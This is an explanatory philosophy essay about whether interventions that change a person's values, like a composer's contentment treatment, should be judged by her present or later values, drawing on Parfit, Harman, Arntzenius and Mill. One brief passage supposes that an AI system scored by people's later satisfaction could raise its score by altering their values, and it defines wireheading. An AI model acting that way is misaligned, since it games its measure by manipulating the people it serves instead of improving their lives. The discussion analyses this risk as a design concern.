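# Judging welfare interventions by people's present values or by their values afterward

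## What is the problem with asking people afterward?

Some things people do to improve a life, such as having children, emigrating or starting a new career, can also change what the person cares about. If the change is deep enough, the person may end up approving of the intervention only because it changed their values. Should the intervention then be judged by the values the person had before, the ones they have now, or a standard that depends on neither? Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, traces the difficulty to the ordinary account of rational choice, on which people act on their beliefs and values. That account gives no guidance to someone whose values will have changed by the time the results arrive.

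A person's present values are what they care about at the moment of decision, and their later values are what they care about once the intervention has taken effect. Judging the intervention by present values gives an earlier verdict, and judging it by later values gives a later verdict.

A clinic offers Ana, a composer, a treatment that would make her lastingly content but end her interest in music. Today she scores a year of her ordinary life at 6 out of 10 and a year after treatment at 2, because the treated year, however cheerful, lacks most of what she lives for. Once treated, she would score a treated year at 9 and an untreated one at 3, because in the untreated year she would see only long hours and worry over something that bores her.

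| | Untreated year | Treated year |
|---|---|---|
| By Ana's present values | 6 | 2 |
| By Ana's later values | 3 | 9 |

Suppose also that the clinic has described the treated life accurately, and that Ana's values would stay roughly the same without the treatment. (The no-action baseline is how her life and values would develop without the intervention.) Real cases are often less clear, especially transformative experiences, which change a person's core values and also give them knowledge that nobody could have without the experience. But Ana's difficulty remains even if she knows everything relevant.

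Asking people afterward is normally sensible. A patient with a new knee knows more about the operation than she did on the waiting list, and she still wants to walk, sleep and be out of pain, so her gladness a year later is evidence about the operation. But the clinic changed Ana's values, so if she is glad a year later, her answer doesn't show whether the gladness comes from the life she now leads or from the values the clinic gave her.

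### How the two verdicts can fall

Ana's combination is one of several. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything, wishes he valued it slightly less, and knows that spending time with his friend Gail would have that effect. He approves of the change in advance and would presumably approve of it afterward. Bricker's *Prudence* (2014) describes a man who sets himself goals in youth, achieves them all, and in old age looks back in disgust at what he now thinks were vain pursuits. Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (2007) describes a philosopher choosing between a teaching post in Oxford and life as a professional folk fiddler in Sweden. He will come to prefer whichever life he picks.

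| Pattern | Earlier verdict | Later verdict | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both approve | For | For | Giang, who wants to loosen up |
| Both reject | Against | Against | A painless addiction that the addict never wanted and always regrets |
| Only the later approves | Against | For | Ana |
| Only the earlier approves | For | Against | The man who comes to despise his own successes |
| Glad either way | For or against | For whichever option the person took | The philosopher and the fiddle |

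"Glad either way" overlaps with the other patterns because it also depends on what the person would have thought after the option they passed up. Ana fits it too. If treated, she would be glad of the treatment (9 against 3), and if untreated, she would be glad she had refused (6 against 2). *Prudence for Changing Selves* (Bykvist 2006) describes the opposite case, in which someone considering marriage knows that they will prefer being single if they marry and being married if they stay single.

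A change is self-endorsing when a person rejects it by their present values but approves of it by the later values it produces. Approval after such a change is weak evidence that the change was good, much as a thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is weak evidence about the weather. The strength of evidence for a claim depends on how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose that 95 in 100 of the clinic's patients end up delighted, and that the delight comes from the treatment's effect on what they want. The same number would then be delighted whether the treated life was good for them or a sad loss, so someone who started at even odds should still be at even odds after reading every testimonial. The testimonials do confirm that the contentment lasts and that the clinic did not lie, but Ana never doubted either.

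A verdict that changes from against to for is not always suspect. Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, mentions a diner who has no wish to try an unfamiliar cuisine but would love it on the first evening. Hardly anyone would hold the diner to the earlier verdict, probably because the diner wanted good food all along and was wrong about where to find it. Ana has made no such mistake. The table sorts people by their verdicts, so she and the diner are in the same row even though their verdicts changed for different reasons.

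*What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (Parfit, 1984) shows that gladness cannot be the whole standard. Someone stays at home to read *King Lear*, skips a party, and never regrets it. If the lack of regret showed that staying in was better than going to the party, the party would also be better than staying in, because they would never have regretted that either. Parfit's solution was to compare how glad the person would be in each case. If they would be very glad of *King Lear* and only mildly glad of the party, staying in was better. Applied to Ana, this comparison favours the treatment, 9 against 6, provided that a point on her later scale is worth as much as a point on her present one, which nothing in the case guarantees.

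### Three theories of welfare

Much depends on what makes a life go well. Parfit sorted the answers into hedonist, desire-fulfilment and objective-list theories, and most philosophers of wellbeing still use his division.

Hedonists think that the best thing for someone is whatever would make their life happiest. On this view, Ana's verdicts matter only as evidence of how she feels. Her 9 is good evidence that treated years feel good, but her 2 is hardly evidence of how they feel, because she bases it on losing music. A hedonist will therefore recommend the treatment unless composing gives Ana more pleasure than the clinic can.

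Parfit preferred a version he called preference-hedonism. He argued that quenching a thirst and reading a tragedy have no feeling in common, and that both are pleasant because people want these experiences while having them. Near the end of his life, Freud refused painkillers because he would rather think in torment than be confusedly euphoric, and for a preference-hedonist the torment was the better state of mind for him. This view gives Ana's music less protection than one might expect, because after treatment she will want her contentment while she has it, just as Freud wanted his clarity.

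On a desire-based theory, a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what they want, and Ana's two verdicts directly conflict. Heathwood, borrowing a distinction from the philosopher Eden Lin, considers two readings of the theory. The "same-world" reading judges each possible life by the desires the person would have in it. The treated life gets 9 and the untreated life gets 6, so Ana should expect to be better off treated. The "actual-world" reading judges every possible life by the desires the person actually has. If Ana refuses, her actual desires are her present ones, and the treated life is worse, 2 against 6. If she accepts, her actual desires become the later ones, and the treated life is better, 9 against 3. Heathwood finds a standard that changes with the choice bizarre and perhaps incoherent, and he chooses the same-world reading.

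Heathwood discusses a case close to Ana's, in which an eccentric billionaire offers you a new city, new friends and a new career. None of these appeals to you, but the offer includes a "complacency pill" that will make you want them all. Heathwood accepts that he would be better off taking the offer, but says he would not even contemplate it. He does not think that refusing is irrational, though he leaves open what makes it rational. So even a philosopher who accepts that the later desires determine how well the new life goes can deny that they determine what to choose.

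Bykvist reaches a similar view of welfare by a different argument. He argues that what counts is how you feel about a life while leading it, and that how you would have felt about a life you never led is irrelevant. This rules out the 2 and the 3 in Ana's table. In his own example, a person in life A scores A at 0 and life B at −2, while the same person in life B would score A at 8 and B at 6. They prefer A whichever life they lead, yet they are indifferent to their life in A and pleased with it in B. Bykvist concludes that preferences between two lives do not determine which is better for the person. But if B is life on a drug that makes people easier to please about everything, his standard favours the drug even though the person rejects it both before and after taking it.

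A desire theorist could object that the treatment frustrates Ana's present desire to be writing music at sixty. Whether this objection succeeds depends on whether a desire still counts once the person has lost it. Choo (2025), in *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being*, describes Gary, who badly wants to live in Japan at twenty-one and loses all interest by his late twenties. When he is thirty, his employer posts him there. Choo's intuition is that living in Japan does nothing for Gary's wellbeing. If frustration works the same way, Ana at sixty loses nothing by not composing. One can reply that Gary wanted to live in Japan only on condition that he went on wanting it. But some desires lack that condition. Bykvist wants to be honest in the future even if he has stopped caring about honesty by then, and he thinks this is typical of personal ideals. If music is an ideal of that kind for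 Ana, the prospect of not missing it doesn't comfort her now.

Objective-list theorists hold that certain things are good for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's examples include knowledge, the development of one's abilities and the awareness of true beauty. On this view too, what is good for Ana doesn't depend on either of her verdicts. A list theorist will probably agree with her present verdict, because she would lose at least two of these goods through the treatment. But other list theorists give more weight to pleasure, and Ana might develop other abilities after the treatment.

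### Wanting now for later

The clash is easier to state in the terms of the English philosopher R. M. Hare, who indexed preferences by time, as Rønnow-Rasmussen explains in *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*. What Ana wants now for the present is a now-for-now preference. What she wants now for her life in ten years is a now-for-then preference, and what she will want in ten years for her life at that time is a then-for-then preference. Her 2 for the treated years is now-for-then, and her 9 is then-for-then.

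Hare went further and required people to have an overriding preference now for satisfying their now-for-now and then-for-then preferences as fully as possible. Ana's 2 doesn't count under this rule, so the treatment is the better choice. Hajdin (1990), in *External and Now-For-Then Preferences in Hare's Theory*, remarks that the requirement can easily look ad hoc. It also handles some ordinary wishes badly. Rønnow-Rasmussen's example is wanting to give money to Oxfam later, even if one will by then have become selfish and want to keep it. People understand such a wish, and many would think it deserves some weight.

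Giving a past preference full weight forever has its own awkward results. Rønnow-Rasmussen also describes Tom, who has inherited his parents' house and does not mind whether he sells it. His sister once strongly opposed a sale and now mildly favours one. If only the strength of a preference matters, Tom should keep the house, even though his sister no longer wants him to.

Hare had a deeper reason for siding with the person who will live the later life. He thought that if I fully know what I would want in some situation, I must now want the same thing, equally strongly, for that situation. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, doubts this. A man can know that he would enjoy causing pain if he were a sadist, yet not want to cause pain in that case, because he judges the preference corrupt. Ana's case is less extreme, but she too can know exactly how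 pleased she would be and still not want to become a person who is pleased by that.

### Creating desires in order to satisfy them

Parfit's best-known case in this area is an offer to make someone's life go better by injecting them with an addictive drug. From then on, they wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful at first. It becomes very painful if it goes unmet for an hour, but Parfit promises ample supplies of the drug for life. The injections bring no pleasure either, and the rest of the person's life stays as it was.

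What Parfit called a summative theory adds up all of a person's fulfilled desires, weighted by strength, and subtracts the frustrated ones. The addict fulfils an intense desire every morning, while a much milder wish not to be an addict goes unfulfilled. If, for illustration, the morning desire counts for 8 and the unfulfilled wish for −3 each day, the drug yields a gain of 5 every day for the rest of the person's life. Parfit thought it absurd to call this a benefit. He proposed counting only global preferences, which are about one's life, or a stretch of it, as a whole. The person prefers beforehand not to become an addict and prefers afterward to be cured, so on the global theory the injection is a harm.

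Heathwood doubts that Parfit's case is coherent. In it, someone badly wants an injection, knows they are getting it and keeps wanting it throughout, yet feels no pleasure. This is hard to reconcile with Parfit's own account of pleasure as experience that people want while having it. If the "addict" does feel pleasure, they seem much like anyone who looks forward to their morning coffee.

Even if Parfit's remedy works for the addict, it does not help Ana. The addict's global preference is the same before and after the injection, which is why the case belongs under "both reject". The treatment would reverse Ana's global preference, from a life with music to a life without it.

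### Who is deciding

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), an Open for Debate post that restates his problem for general readers, Pettigrew separates people's choices about their own lives from the question of which interventions a government may legitimately make in those lives. If Ana takes the treatment herself, she is gambling with her own life. Pettigrew thinks she owes her future selves some consideration but may give her present values extra weight, which leaves her a good deal of latitude.

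Her husband doesn't have that freedom if he slips the drug into her coffee, and neither does a health ministry that orders her treatment. They need a reason they can give Ana now, while she is refusing. "You will thank us" is a poor reason, because a strong enough drug would make her thank them for almost anything they did to her.

An AI system instructed to promote Ana's wellbeing is in the ministry's position, but its designers may also score it by how satisfied she later says she is. If they do, it could get a high score by changing Ana, which might be easier than finding her better commissions, and it could do this without any malice. This is one reason some proposed designs have the AI score future outcomes by people's present values instead.

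Wireheading means raising a measure of wellbeing by acting directly on the brain or on the measure, without improving the life that the measure should track. Whether Ana's treatment counts as wireheading depends on the theory of welfare. A hedonist would say her contentment is itself the good, while Ana today sees it only as a sign that things are going well.

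## Is the fact that you will be glad a reason to do it?

Ana's gladness after treatment would be poor evidence that the treatment was good for her. Yet people often base decisions on whether they will be glad afterward, usually with good results. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes an evening when she could work on a paper or see a film. She realised that she would be glad the next day if she worked, and concluded she should work. Someone choosing between a lucrative job with eighty-hour weeks and a modest one that leaves time for family might decide in the same way. Harman thinks such reasoning is usually good, and asks why it seems to go wrong in some cases.

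### The teenager and the deaf child

In one of these cases, a fourteen-year-old is deciding whether to conceive a child. She knows that motherhood will be easier when she is older, and that having a child now would make it much harder to get a good education. But she knows that if she has the child, she will love him and won't wish she had waited. She reasons that she should do it because she will be glad she did.

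In another case, a couple's baby, Stevie, is deaf. They could give him a cochlear implant, a device that stimulates the auditory nerve so the user can perceive sound and speech. They have deaf friends whose interests, friendships and personalities have been greatly shaped by deafness, and who do not wish a doctor had cured them as babies. The parents expect Stevie to turn out much the same way, and expect to love him as he is and be glad they refused the implant. They conclude that they should refuse it.

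Harman thinks both conclusions are wrong. She believes that deafness deprives a person of more than it gives, which many deaf people deny. Howard (2015), in *Transforming Others*, doesn't share her view either, and thinks refusing the implant may be right even though the parents' argument for refusing is bad. The teenager's case does not depend on this dispute, since few people would advise her to go ahead.

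To find the mistake, Harman first sets aside cases where the later gladness would be unreasonable or would rest on misleading evidence. A drug might make someone happy with terrible choices while they were making them, or an explorer might come home delighted with a discovery that was never real. Neither the teenager nor Stevie's parents are in that position. Their reasoning, spelled out, has four steps:

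1. I will be glad I made this choice, and my gladness will be reasonable and will not rest on misleading evidence.
2. If I can expect to prefer something reasonably in the future, and I will be no worse at judging it then, I should prefer it now.
3. So I should prefer this choice now.
4. So I should make it.

Harman rejects the second step, which she calls Reflection for Desires. One could instead reject the first step on the grounds that a mother's love clouds her judgement, but Harman replies that the mother may see everything clearly. At thirty she can admit that waiting would have meant more schooling, less strain, and a relationship with another child that was just as good or better. She still doesn't wish she had waited, because she loves her son in particular, and he would not exist if she had.

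At fourteen, she does not yet have a child to love in this way. The lost schooling and the strain already count against conceiving, and nothing outweighs them. So although she can foresee that at thirty she will reasonably prefer to have had the child, that preference is not reasonable at fourteen. If Harman is right about this, step 2 is false.

Stevie's case is harder because he exists whatever his parents decide. Harman assumes that the implant would have been better for him and for everyone else, yet she thinks his parents can reasonably prefer him as he is because they love the character he has grown into. This is the least secure part of her argument. If they believed the implant would have made their son better off, we might expect them to wish he had received it, for his sake. Setiya (2014), in *The Ethics of Existence*, agrees that people should often affirm an ill-advised decision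 to have a child, but explains this by the moral importance of the child's existence rather than by love. That explanation fits the teenager's case but does not obviously support the preference of Stevie's parents.

Harman finds the same mistake in a more general argument that some deaf adults make. They are glad that nobody cured them as babies, and they infer that everyone should have preferred this at the time and should prefer it for deaf babies now. Harman agrees that their gladness is reasonable but rejects the inference, because a baby has no character yet for deafness to have shaped. Ana would have to make the same inference to take the clinic's testimonials as advice. A patient who has lived contentedly for ten years since treatment may have good reason to prefer the life she now has, but Ana has not lived any of that life.

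### Deferring to a future self

Step 2 is attractive because a future self looks like an expert. She will have seen how things turned out, and people generally defer to someone who knows more. In *Belief and the Will* (1984), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule of this kind for beliefs, which he called Reflection:

P₁(A | P₂(A) = x) = x

Here P₁ is a person's confidence now and P₂ is their confidence later. If they assume that they will later believe A to degree x, they should believe A to degree x already. Someone who knows that tomorrow's evidence will leave them 80% sure that a bridge is unsafe should be 80% sure today, because the existence of such evidence is itself evidence. *Reflections on reflection* (1994) recounts that van Fraassen supported the rule with a Dutch book argument, which aims to show that a bookmaker could sell anyone who breaks the rule a series of bets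 that loses money whatever happens.

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, states a parallel rule for desires, Desire Reflection:

Des₁(X) = E₁[Des₂(X)] = Σ p(v) × v

Des₁(X) is how desirable X is to the person now, and Des₂(X) is how desirable it will be to them later. E₁ stands for the average they now expect, which they calculate by multiplying each value v they might later give X by its probability p(v) and adding the results.

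Suppose someone is thinking of renting a flat near a railway and will visit it on Saturday. They think there is a 70% chance that they will find it quiet and value it at 8, and a 30% chance that they will find it noisy and value it at 3. Today they should value it at 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 3 = 6.5. If they valued it at 8 today, they would be ignoring the 30% chance of disappointment.

The rule allows tastes to change. In Arntzenius's example, someone can prefer bananas today and know that they will prefer oranges tomorrow, as long as they already want an orange for tomorrow's lunch. This is close to Hare's requirement that what people want now for a later time should match what they will want then.

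Arntzenius also describes a customer who would pay 10 cents today to change Thursday's order from juice to coffee, and who knows that tomorrow they will pay 10 cents to change it back. The merchant ends up with 20 cents and the customer with the original juice. Arntzenius admits that a customer who foresees this can decline the first switch, but he still finds something worrying in desires that reverse so predictably.

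Desire Reflection has an odd implication for Ana, which is that whether she should accept the treatment depends on how likely she thinks she is to accept it. After treatment, she would score a treated year at 9 and an untreated year at 3; without it, she would score them at 2 and 6. If she is 90% sure that she will accept, she should now value a treated year at 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3 and an untreated one at 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 6 = 3.3, so she should accept. If she is 90% sure that she will refuse, the values are 2.7 and 5.7, so she should refuse. The answer changes at a 40% chance of accepting.

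Arntzenius relies only on Weak Desire Reflection, not the full rule. The weak version forbids foreseeable reversals that come about merely through new evidence, and he takes no stand on whether scores given at different times can be compared at all. He defends this version with the example of a friend who starts out with exactly your beliefs and values, then learns something you don't know. The friend may not tell you what it is, but may tell you what to do. Arntzenius thinks you should surely take the advice, and should equally take advice from a future self who differs from you only in knowing more.

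### Learning and installed approval

David Christensen's 1991 objection to van Fraassen shows why the restriction matters. Suppose a drug makes people confident that they can fly. Someone who is going to take it tomorrow can predict that they will then be almost certain they can fly. By van Fraassen's formula, that prediction should make them almost certain now that they will be able to fly. But it shouldn't, because the drug will give them the belief without giving them any evidence about flying. Forgetting causes a similar problem. In a year, most people will be unsure what they ate for breakfast today, but that is no reason for them to be unsure now.

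A later verdict is therefore evidence when it comes from something the person has learned, but not when the change merely produced it. *Desire Reflection* (2008), a blog post on Arntzenius's paper, makes the same distinction for desires as for beliefs. It argues that deferring to later desires makes sense only for people who expect their desires to change in response to relevant evidence and not because of "knocks on the head".

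Arntzenius's example of a friend helps test whether later gladness comes from learning. A friend who shared the reluctant diner's love of good food could try the unfamiliar cuisine first and recommend it, so the diner's later delight comes from learning. Now suppose that someone with Ana's present values follows the clinic's patients for years and learns everything about their days, marriages and sleep. This friend would still rate a treated year at 2 and tell Ana to refuse. The friend differs from the treated Ana only in not having had the treatment, so the treatment itself, rather than learning, causes the rise from 2 to 9.

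Real changes usually mix the two. If the clinic's brochure had left out how well its patients sleep, and Ana cares about sleep, the friend might return with a rating of 4 instead of 2. Ana should then change her rating to 4 too. The other five points would have no bearing on whether she should accept, and 4 is still less than the 6 she gives her ordinary life.

The friend would also tell the fourteen-year-old to wait, even after hearing how lovable the child would be, because the friend would not yet love him. The girl's later gladness would be reasonable, unlike a delusion about flying, but a judgment can be reasonable once someone holds it without giving them a reason to act beforehand. Ana's later gladness might be reasonable too. In *Personal Value, Biographical Identity, and Retrospective Attitudes*, Golub (2019) argues that people's personal attachments, and who their lives have made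 them, often keep them from wishing for a better past. Ten years after treatment, Ana might treasure the friends and memories she owed to it, but she would probably also treasure whatever ten years without it had given her.

Harman explains her own good evening's work in a similar way. Working on the paper would make things better, and this fact explains why she would be glad and gives her a reason to work. Her gladness is a sign of what makes working the right choice, but doesn't itself make it right. She therefore treats future gladness as a reason to believe that one should do something, though other facts can defeat that reason. Her partial list of defeaters includes unreasonable gladness, misleading evidence, love for someone whom the choice affects, and an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. Ana's case fits the last, since after treatment she would hardly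 recognise herself in a woman who devoted her evenings to string quartets.

Harman's closest case to Ana's is someone thinking of joining the Army Reserves in peacetime, who now likes challenging authority and doesn't mind being lazy. Service will make them tough and respectful, and they will come to value those traits. Harman concedes that "I'll be glad I did it" may sound convincing here, but she rejects it. The philosopher Philip Pettit suggested to her that her counterexamples all depend on love, so Reflection for Desires might still hold in other cases. She answered that once the general principle has failed, nobody has a reason to believe the restricted one. But a restricted principle can have its own supporting argument, as Arntzenius's does. His argument covers changes in information, though, and the reservist's change is mostly one of character.

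Some people will say that the treated Ana has learned that contentment is worth more than music. If there are truths about what is worth wanting, people can presumably discover them, and a change of values might be such a discovery. Howard makes a related point about John Rawls's example of a patient whose philosophical belief is changed by a psychiatrist's treatment and who later approves. Howard agrees that the approval adds little if the treatment simply implanted it. But the patient may have developed values over time for which they can give independent reasons, and everyone's values have causes of some kind. Ana can reply that she already knows the reasons her later self would give, such as calm and free evenings, and that the treatment would change only how much they mattered to her. She would need some reason other than her later approval to think that the treatment improves people's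 judgement. A treatment that stops a composer from feeling the appeal of music seems more likely to damage their judgement.

Learning does not make every later preference a good guide either. The post on Arntzenius's paper describes a woman who can pay $1 for a lottery ticket with an even chance of winning $1,000. Because of an administrative error, she also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning without a ticket. She should obviously buy one. Later she forgets whether she did, and then finds out whether she won. Whatever the result, she will hope that she didn't buy a ticket, because she would then have an extra dollar. She can foresee this preference, and it comes from true information, but it is no reason to keep her dollar. By then she will treat the result as settled, whereas today her choice affects whether she wins. When Arntzenius defends his weak rule for chancy outcomes, he considers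 only information about the world before the act, which excludes this case.

### Consulting every possible future

Howard instead thinks these arguments go wrong because they consider only one future. Harman notices this problem too. If the fourteen-year-old waits, she will have a different child in her twenties, love that child, and be glad she waited. The same reasoning then implies both that she should conceive now and that she shouldn't. Howard thinks even Harman's good example has this fault. If the alternative to working on the paper were an evening with an old friend, Harman might be glad whichever she chose, so her gladness about the paper would not show that working was better.

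Howard therefore proposes that future gladness can justify an action when the person would reasonably be glad of it and would reasonably have regretted the alternative. Howard is mainly concerned with what parents may do to their children, but also applies the rule to people's own choices. Unlike Harman, Howard doesn't automatically discount gladness that comes from a transformative experience, because doing so would also rule out many ordinary decisions, such as making a child take piano lessons.

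The rule needs a check on whether the gladness is reliable. Howard borrows a story from the journalist A. J. Liebling about an old clown who blessed his father for breaking his legs when he was a child, so that he would walk comically. The father could have predicted his son's gladness, but he would have had to admit that breaking the boy's legs would leave him with far fewer options, and that the gladness might only be a way of coping. If the father had spared the legs, his son would have been glad of that too, and nobody would have had reason to doubt that gladness.

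| Choice | Attitude if it is made | Attitude if it is not | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working on the paper instead of seeing a film | Glad | Regretful | Work |
| Breaking the boy's legs | Glad, but perhaps only coping | Glad | Leave his legs alone |
| Giving Stevie an implant | Glad | Glad | No answer |
| Going to school, for Milo in *The Phantom Tollbooth* | Wishes he had stayed out | Wishes he had gone | No answer |

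Ana would be glad either way, so her case looks like Stevie's. Harman and Howard both hold that people in this position can still choose wrongly. The teenager would be glad either way, but conceiving at fourteen would still be a mistake. Howard concludes that when people's attitudes don't settle the matter, they have to keep deliberating on other grounds.

Parfit's comparison of degrees of gladness would favour the treatment, but Harman gives a counterexample to using it to decide what one ought to do. Mary has four children and can barely support them. A fifth would leave her and the other four considerably worse off, so she should not have one. If she doesn't, she will be mildly glad of her good sense. If she does, she will love the baby so much that she can't bear the thought of its not existing. She would be gladder after the worse choice because love is a stronger feeling than prudence.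 Howard also refuses to compare degrees of gladness, since the act may transform the values that produce them.

One could instead apply Howard's check on reliability and discount the treated Ana's gladness as implanted. That would leave only her gladness at having refused, so she should refuse. But this result comes from the distinction between learned and installed approval. Considering the future in which she refuses adds very little, because her values would stay roughly as they are and her gladness would mostly repeat her present judgment.

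## Does someone who has lived both ways judge best?

A friend who studied the clinic's patients for years would still not know firsthand what being treated is like. The treated Ana would know, and she would also remember composing, so she could claim to be the only person who has lived both of the lives open to her.

The English philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the best-known argument for trusting someone who has lived both ways. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), he held that actions are right so far as they promote happiness, and that happiness is pleasure and the absence of pain. Critics had long dismissed views like this as fit only for pigs. Crisp (1997), in *Mill on Utilitarianism*, illustrates the difficulty with an angel who offers you the life of the composer Joseph Haydn or that of an oyster. Haydn had 77 years of music, success and field sports. The oyster's only pleasure is mild, like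 floating very drunk in a warm bath, but it can live as long as you like. If pleasures differ only in intensity and duration, and a year of Haydn's life is worth 100 while a year of the oyster's is worth 1, the oyster is ahead after 7,700 years. Mill avoided this conclusion by arguing that pleasures also differ in quality, and that people who have experienced both can tell which is better.

### Mill's test

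The test has five steps:

1. Find people who know both pleasures and are equally able to appreciate and enjoy both.
2. Ask which they prefer simply as a pleasure, leaving aside any feeling that they morally ought to prefer it. If all or almost all of them clearly prefer one, it is the more desirable.
3. Ask how far the preference goes. If they would keep that pleasure even though more discontent comes with it, and would not give it up for any amount of the other that they are capable of enjoying, it is superior in quality.
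4. If the judges differ, follow the majority.
5. Accept the result as final.

Mill defended the last step by arguing that people have no other way to compare even quantities of feeling. Only someone who has had both a toothache and a migraine, for example, can say which hurts more. He thought that qualified judges would choose a life that uses the intellect, the imagination and the moral feelings. He wrote that it is "better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied", and that a fool who disagrees does so because he knows only his own side.

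The argument is much older than Mill. Gibbs (1986), in *Higher and Lower Pleasures*, finds a close parallel in Plato's *Republic*, where the wise decide which life is most pleasant because only they have experienced every kind of pleasure. Neither Plato nor Mill thought that having lived both ways was enough. Plato also required insight and reasoning, and Mill wanted judges in the habit of observing themselves.

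Step 3 can seem too demanding. Beaumont (2021), in *J. S. Mill on Higher Pleasures and Modes of Existence*, discusses the common objection that most people would give up a little of their reading for a great deal of dessert. Crisp would similarly give up *Northanger Abbey*, keeping the rest of Jane Austen, for a huge variety of lower pleasures. Beaumont and Crisp both find Mill more convincing when the judges compare whole ways of living, since a reader's life can include dessert. Ana is also choosing between whole ways of living, rather than between an hour of string quartets and an hour of calm.

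The test seems to favour the treatment. The treated Ana has lived both ways and prefers the treated life, 9 against 3, while the untreated Ana, like Mill's fool, seems to know only one side. But some of Mill's own examples point the other way. He says that no intelligent person would agree to become a fool, even if convinced that the fool was more satisfied. Someone who refuses that offer has never been a fool, so they are judging before the change. Mill trusts their judgement because he thinks the intelligent person already knows the fool's pleasures. Crisp similarly argues that humans know far more about a pig's life than a pig knows about theirs, because humans also eat, drink, sleep, play and have sex. The untreated Ana has had contented afternoons, but she may not know what a lifetime of contentment is like, because it may be more than a long series of them.

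Mill also distinguished happiness from contentment, which comes most easily to those with small capacities for enjoyment. He would probably say that the clinic offers Ana only contentment. The clinic could answer that this assumes the point in dispute, because the judges are supposed to decide which of her lives was happier.

### Do the judges discover value or create it?

Depending on how one reads the test, the judges' preference is either evidence that a pleasure is better or what makes it better.

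Crisp defends the evidential reading. People call a pain sharp because it is sharp, and their saying so doesn't make it sharp. Mill treats judgements of quality like judgements of intensity, so Crisp thinks the judges must be reporting something in both cases. Clark (2010), in *Love, Poetry, and the Good Life*, agrees that the judges' authority is "evidential, not constitutive", and compares them to an oil painter who sees a difference between two white pigments that most people miss.

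Mill's wording gives the constitutive reading some support. He offers the test to explain what he means by a difference in quality, and he says there can be no appeal from the result. In *Liberty, the Higher Pleasures, and Mill's Missing Science of Ethnic Jokes*, Millgram places him near philosophers who treat preferences as the ultimate standard but allow that some are mistaken. Many of them correct a person's preferences by asking what that person would want if they knew more, while Mill asks people with more experience.

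Suppose that 60 out of 100 qualified judges prefer composing to the contentment the clinic produces. The clinic then treats 30 of those 60 and they change sides, so 70 now prefer contentment. If the judges' preference creates value, the treatment has made contentment the better way to live. If their preference is only evidence of which life is better, the treatment has made that evidence unreliable. Someone who thinks the preference creates value can reply that the 30 are no longer qualified, but then needs a standard for judges that doesn't depend on what they prefer.

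The evidential reading is more plausible for this reason, and it can also explain why Mill calls the verdict final. Beaumont separates the conditions under which one pleasure is better from those under which people are justified in believing that it is. The judges' verdict might be final because nobody has better evidence, even though it can be wrong.

On this reading, the treated Ana is a witness, and how much weight her verdict deserves depends on how reliable she is. The same goes for a majority. Crisp defends majority rule on the grounds that the majority is more likely to be right than the minority. This is true if each judge is more likely to be right than wrong and they make their mistakes independently. If three such judges each have a 70% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 78% of the time. But if one treatment produces all three verdicts, so that they are right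 or wrong together, three judges are no better than one. And if each judge has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority of three independent judges will be right only about 35% of the time. The approval of a thousand treated patients may therefore be little better as evidence than the approval of one.

### People who lose the capacity

Mill knew that many people seem to choose against his ranking of pleasures. Some give in to temptation, like those who ruin their health with indulgences while knowing that health is the greater good, so their behaviour doesn't show what they think is better. People who start out with youthful enthusiasm for everything noble and later sink into indolence and selfishness are harder for Mill to explain, because they have lived both ways and have apparently settled for the lower pleasures.

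Mill answered that these people never chose the lower pleasures over the higher ones, because by then they could no longer enjoy the higher. He called the capacity for nobler feelings "a very tender plant" that hostile influences or neglect can kill. He thought it soon dies in most young people if their work and company give them no chance to exercise it. Mill doubted that anyone who remained equally susceptible to both kinds of pleasure had ever knowingly and calmly preferred the lower.

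Clark describes how Mill, at twenty, stopped enjoying books and music in the autumn of 1826 and realised that achieving all his political aims would not make him happy. He recovered gradually, with help from Wordsworth's poetry. Clark thinks aesthetic and emotional sensibilities are partly like skills, which people sharpen with practice and lose through misuse or a lack of anything suitable to practise on. If someone had asked Mill that autumn how much music was worth, his answer would have reflected his state of mind more than the value of music.

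Mill's answer implies that experience can disqualify a judge as well as qualify one. A man of sixty who has known both ways of living may be a worse judge than he was at twenty, when he knew only one. Having lived both ways therefore gives the treated Ana no advantage as a judge. She finds composing boring because the treatment ended her interest in music, so she is in the same position as Mill's indolent sixty-year-old. She remembers being a composer but can no longer enjoy what a composer enjoys, and Mill required judges who could enjoy both ways of living.

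The clinic could object that Mill has made his view impossible to refute. If coming to prefer the lower pleasure proves that someone has lost the capacity for the higher, no judge could ever count against him. To avoid this, Mill needs a test of people's capacities that doesn't rely on their preferences. After treatment, Ana could listen to two performances of a quartet and say which was better, or report whether a slow movement still moved her. If she did as well as before and still chose the quiet life, Mill would have to accept her as a judge. But as the clinic describes its treatment, she would fail, because even if she could still tell which performance was better, she would no longer care about what she heard.

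She might reply that losing interest in something can be a discovery. Clark argues that Mill's crisis was partly an insight, because he learned from it that his father's strict education had neglected needs he hadn't known he had. That is a fair point about some losses of interest, but Mill came out of his crisis able to enjoy poetry and affection more than before. Ana would become more content, but nothing in the clinic's description suggests that she would be able to appreciate anything new.

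The clinic can also use Mill's answer against Ana as she is now. Perhaps she gives a treated year only 2 because years of deadlines have destroyed her capacity for plain contentment. Crisp quotes a similar worry from the philosopher Alan Ryan, who wrote that a half-hearted sensualist cannot estimate the attractions of debauchery. Crisp thinks this is true of some people, possibly including Mill, but he knows many philosophers who are good judges of philosophy and clearly enjoy physical pleasures too. Ana's friends could probably say whether she is like them.

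Even if she is, she has never lived the treated life. By the time she knew what that life was like, she would have lost the capacity for music she has today. Mill required a judge to have both the capacity and the experience at the same time, which partly explains why other philosophers have turned to imaginary advisers who know everything about both lives.

### Objections to the experienced judge

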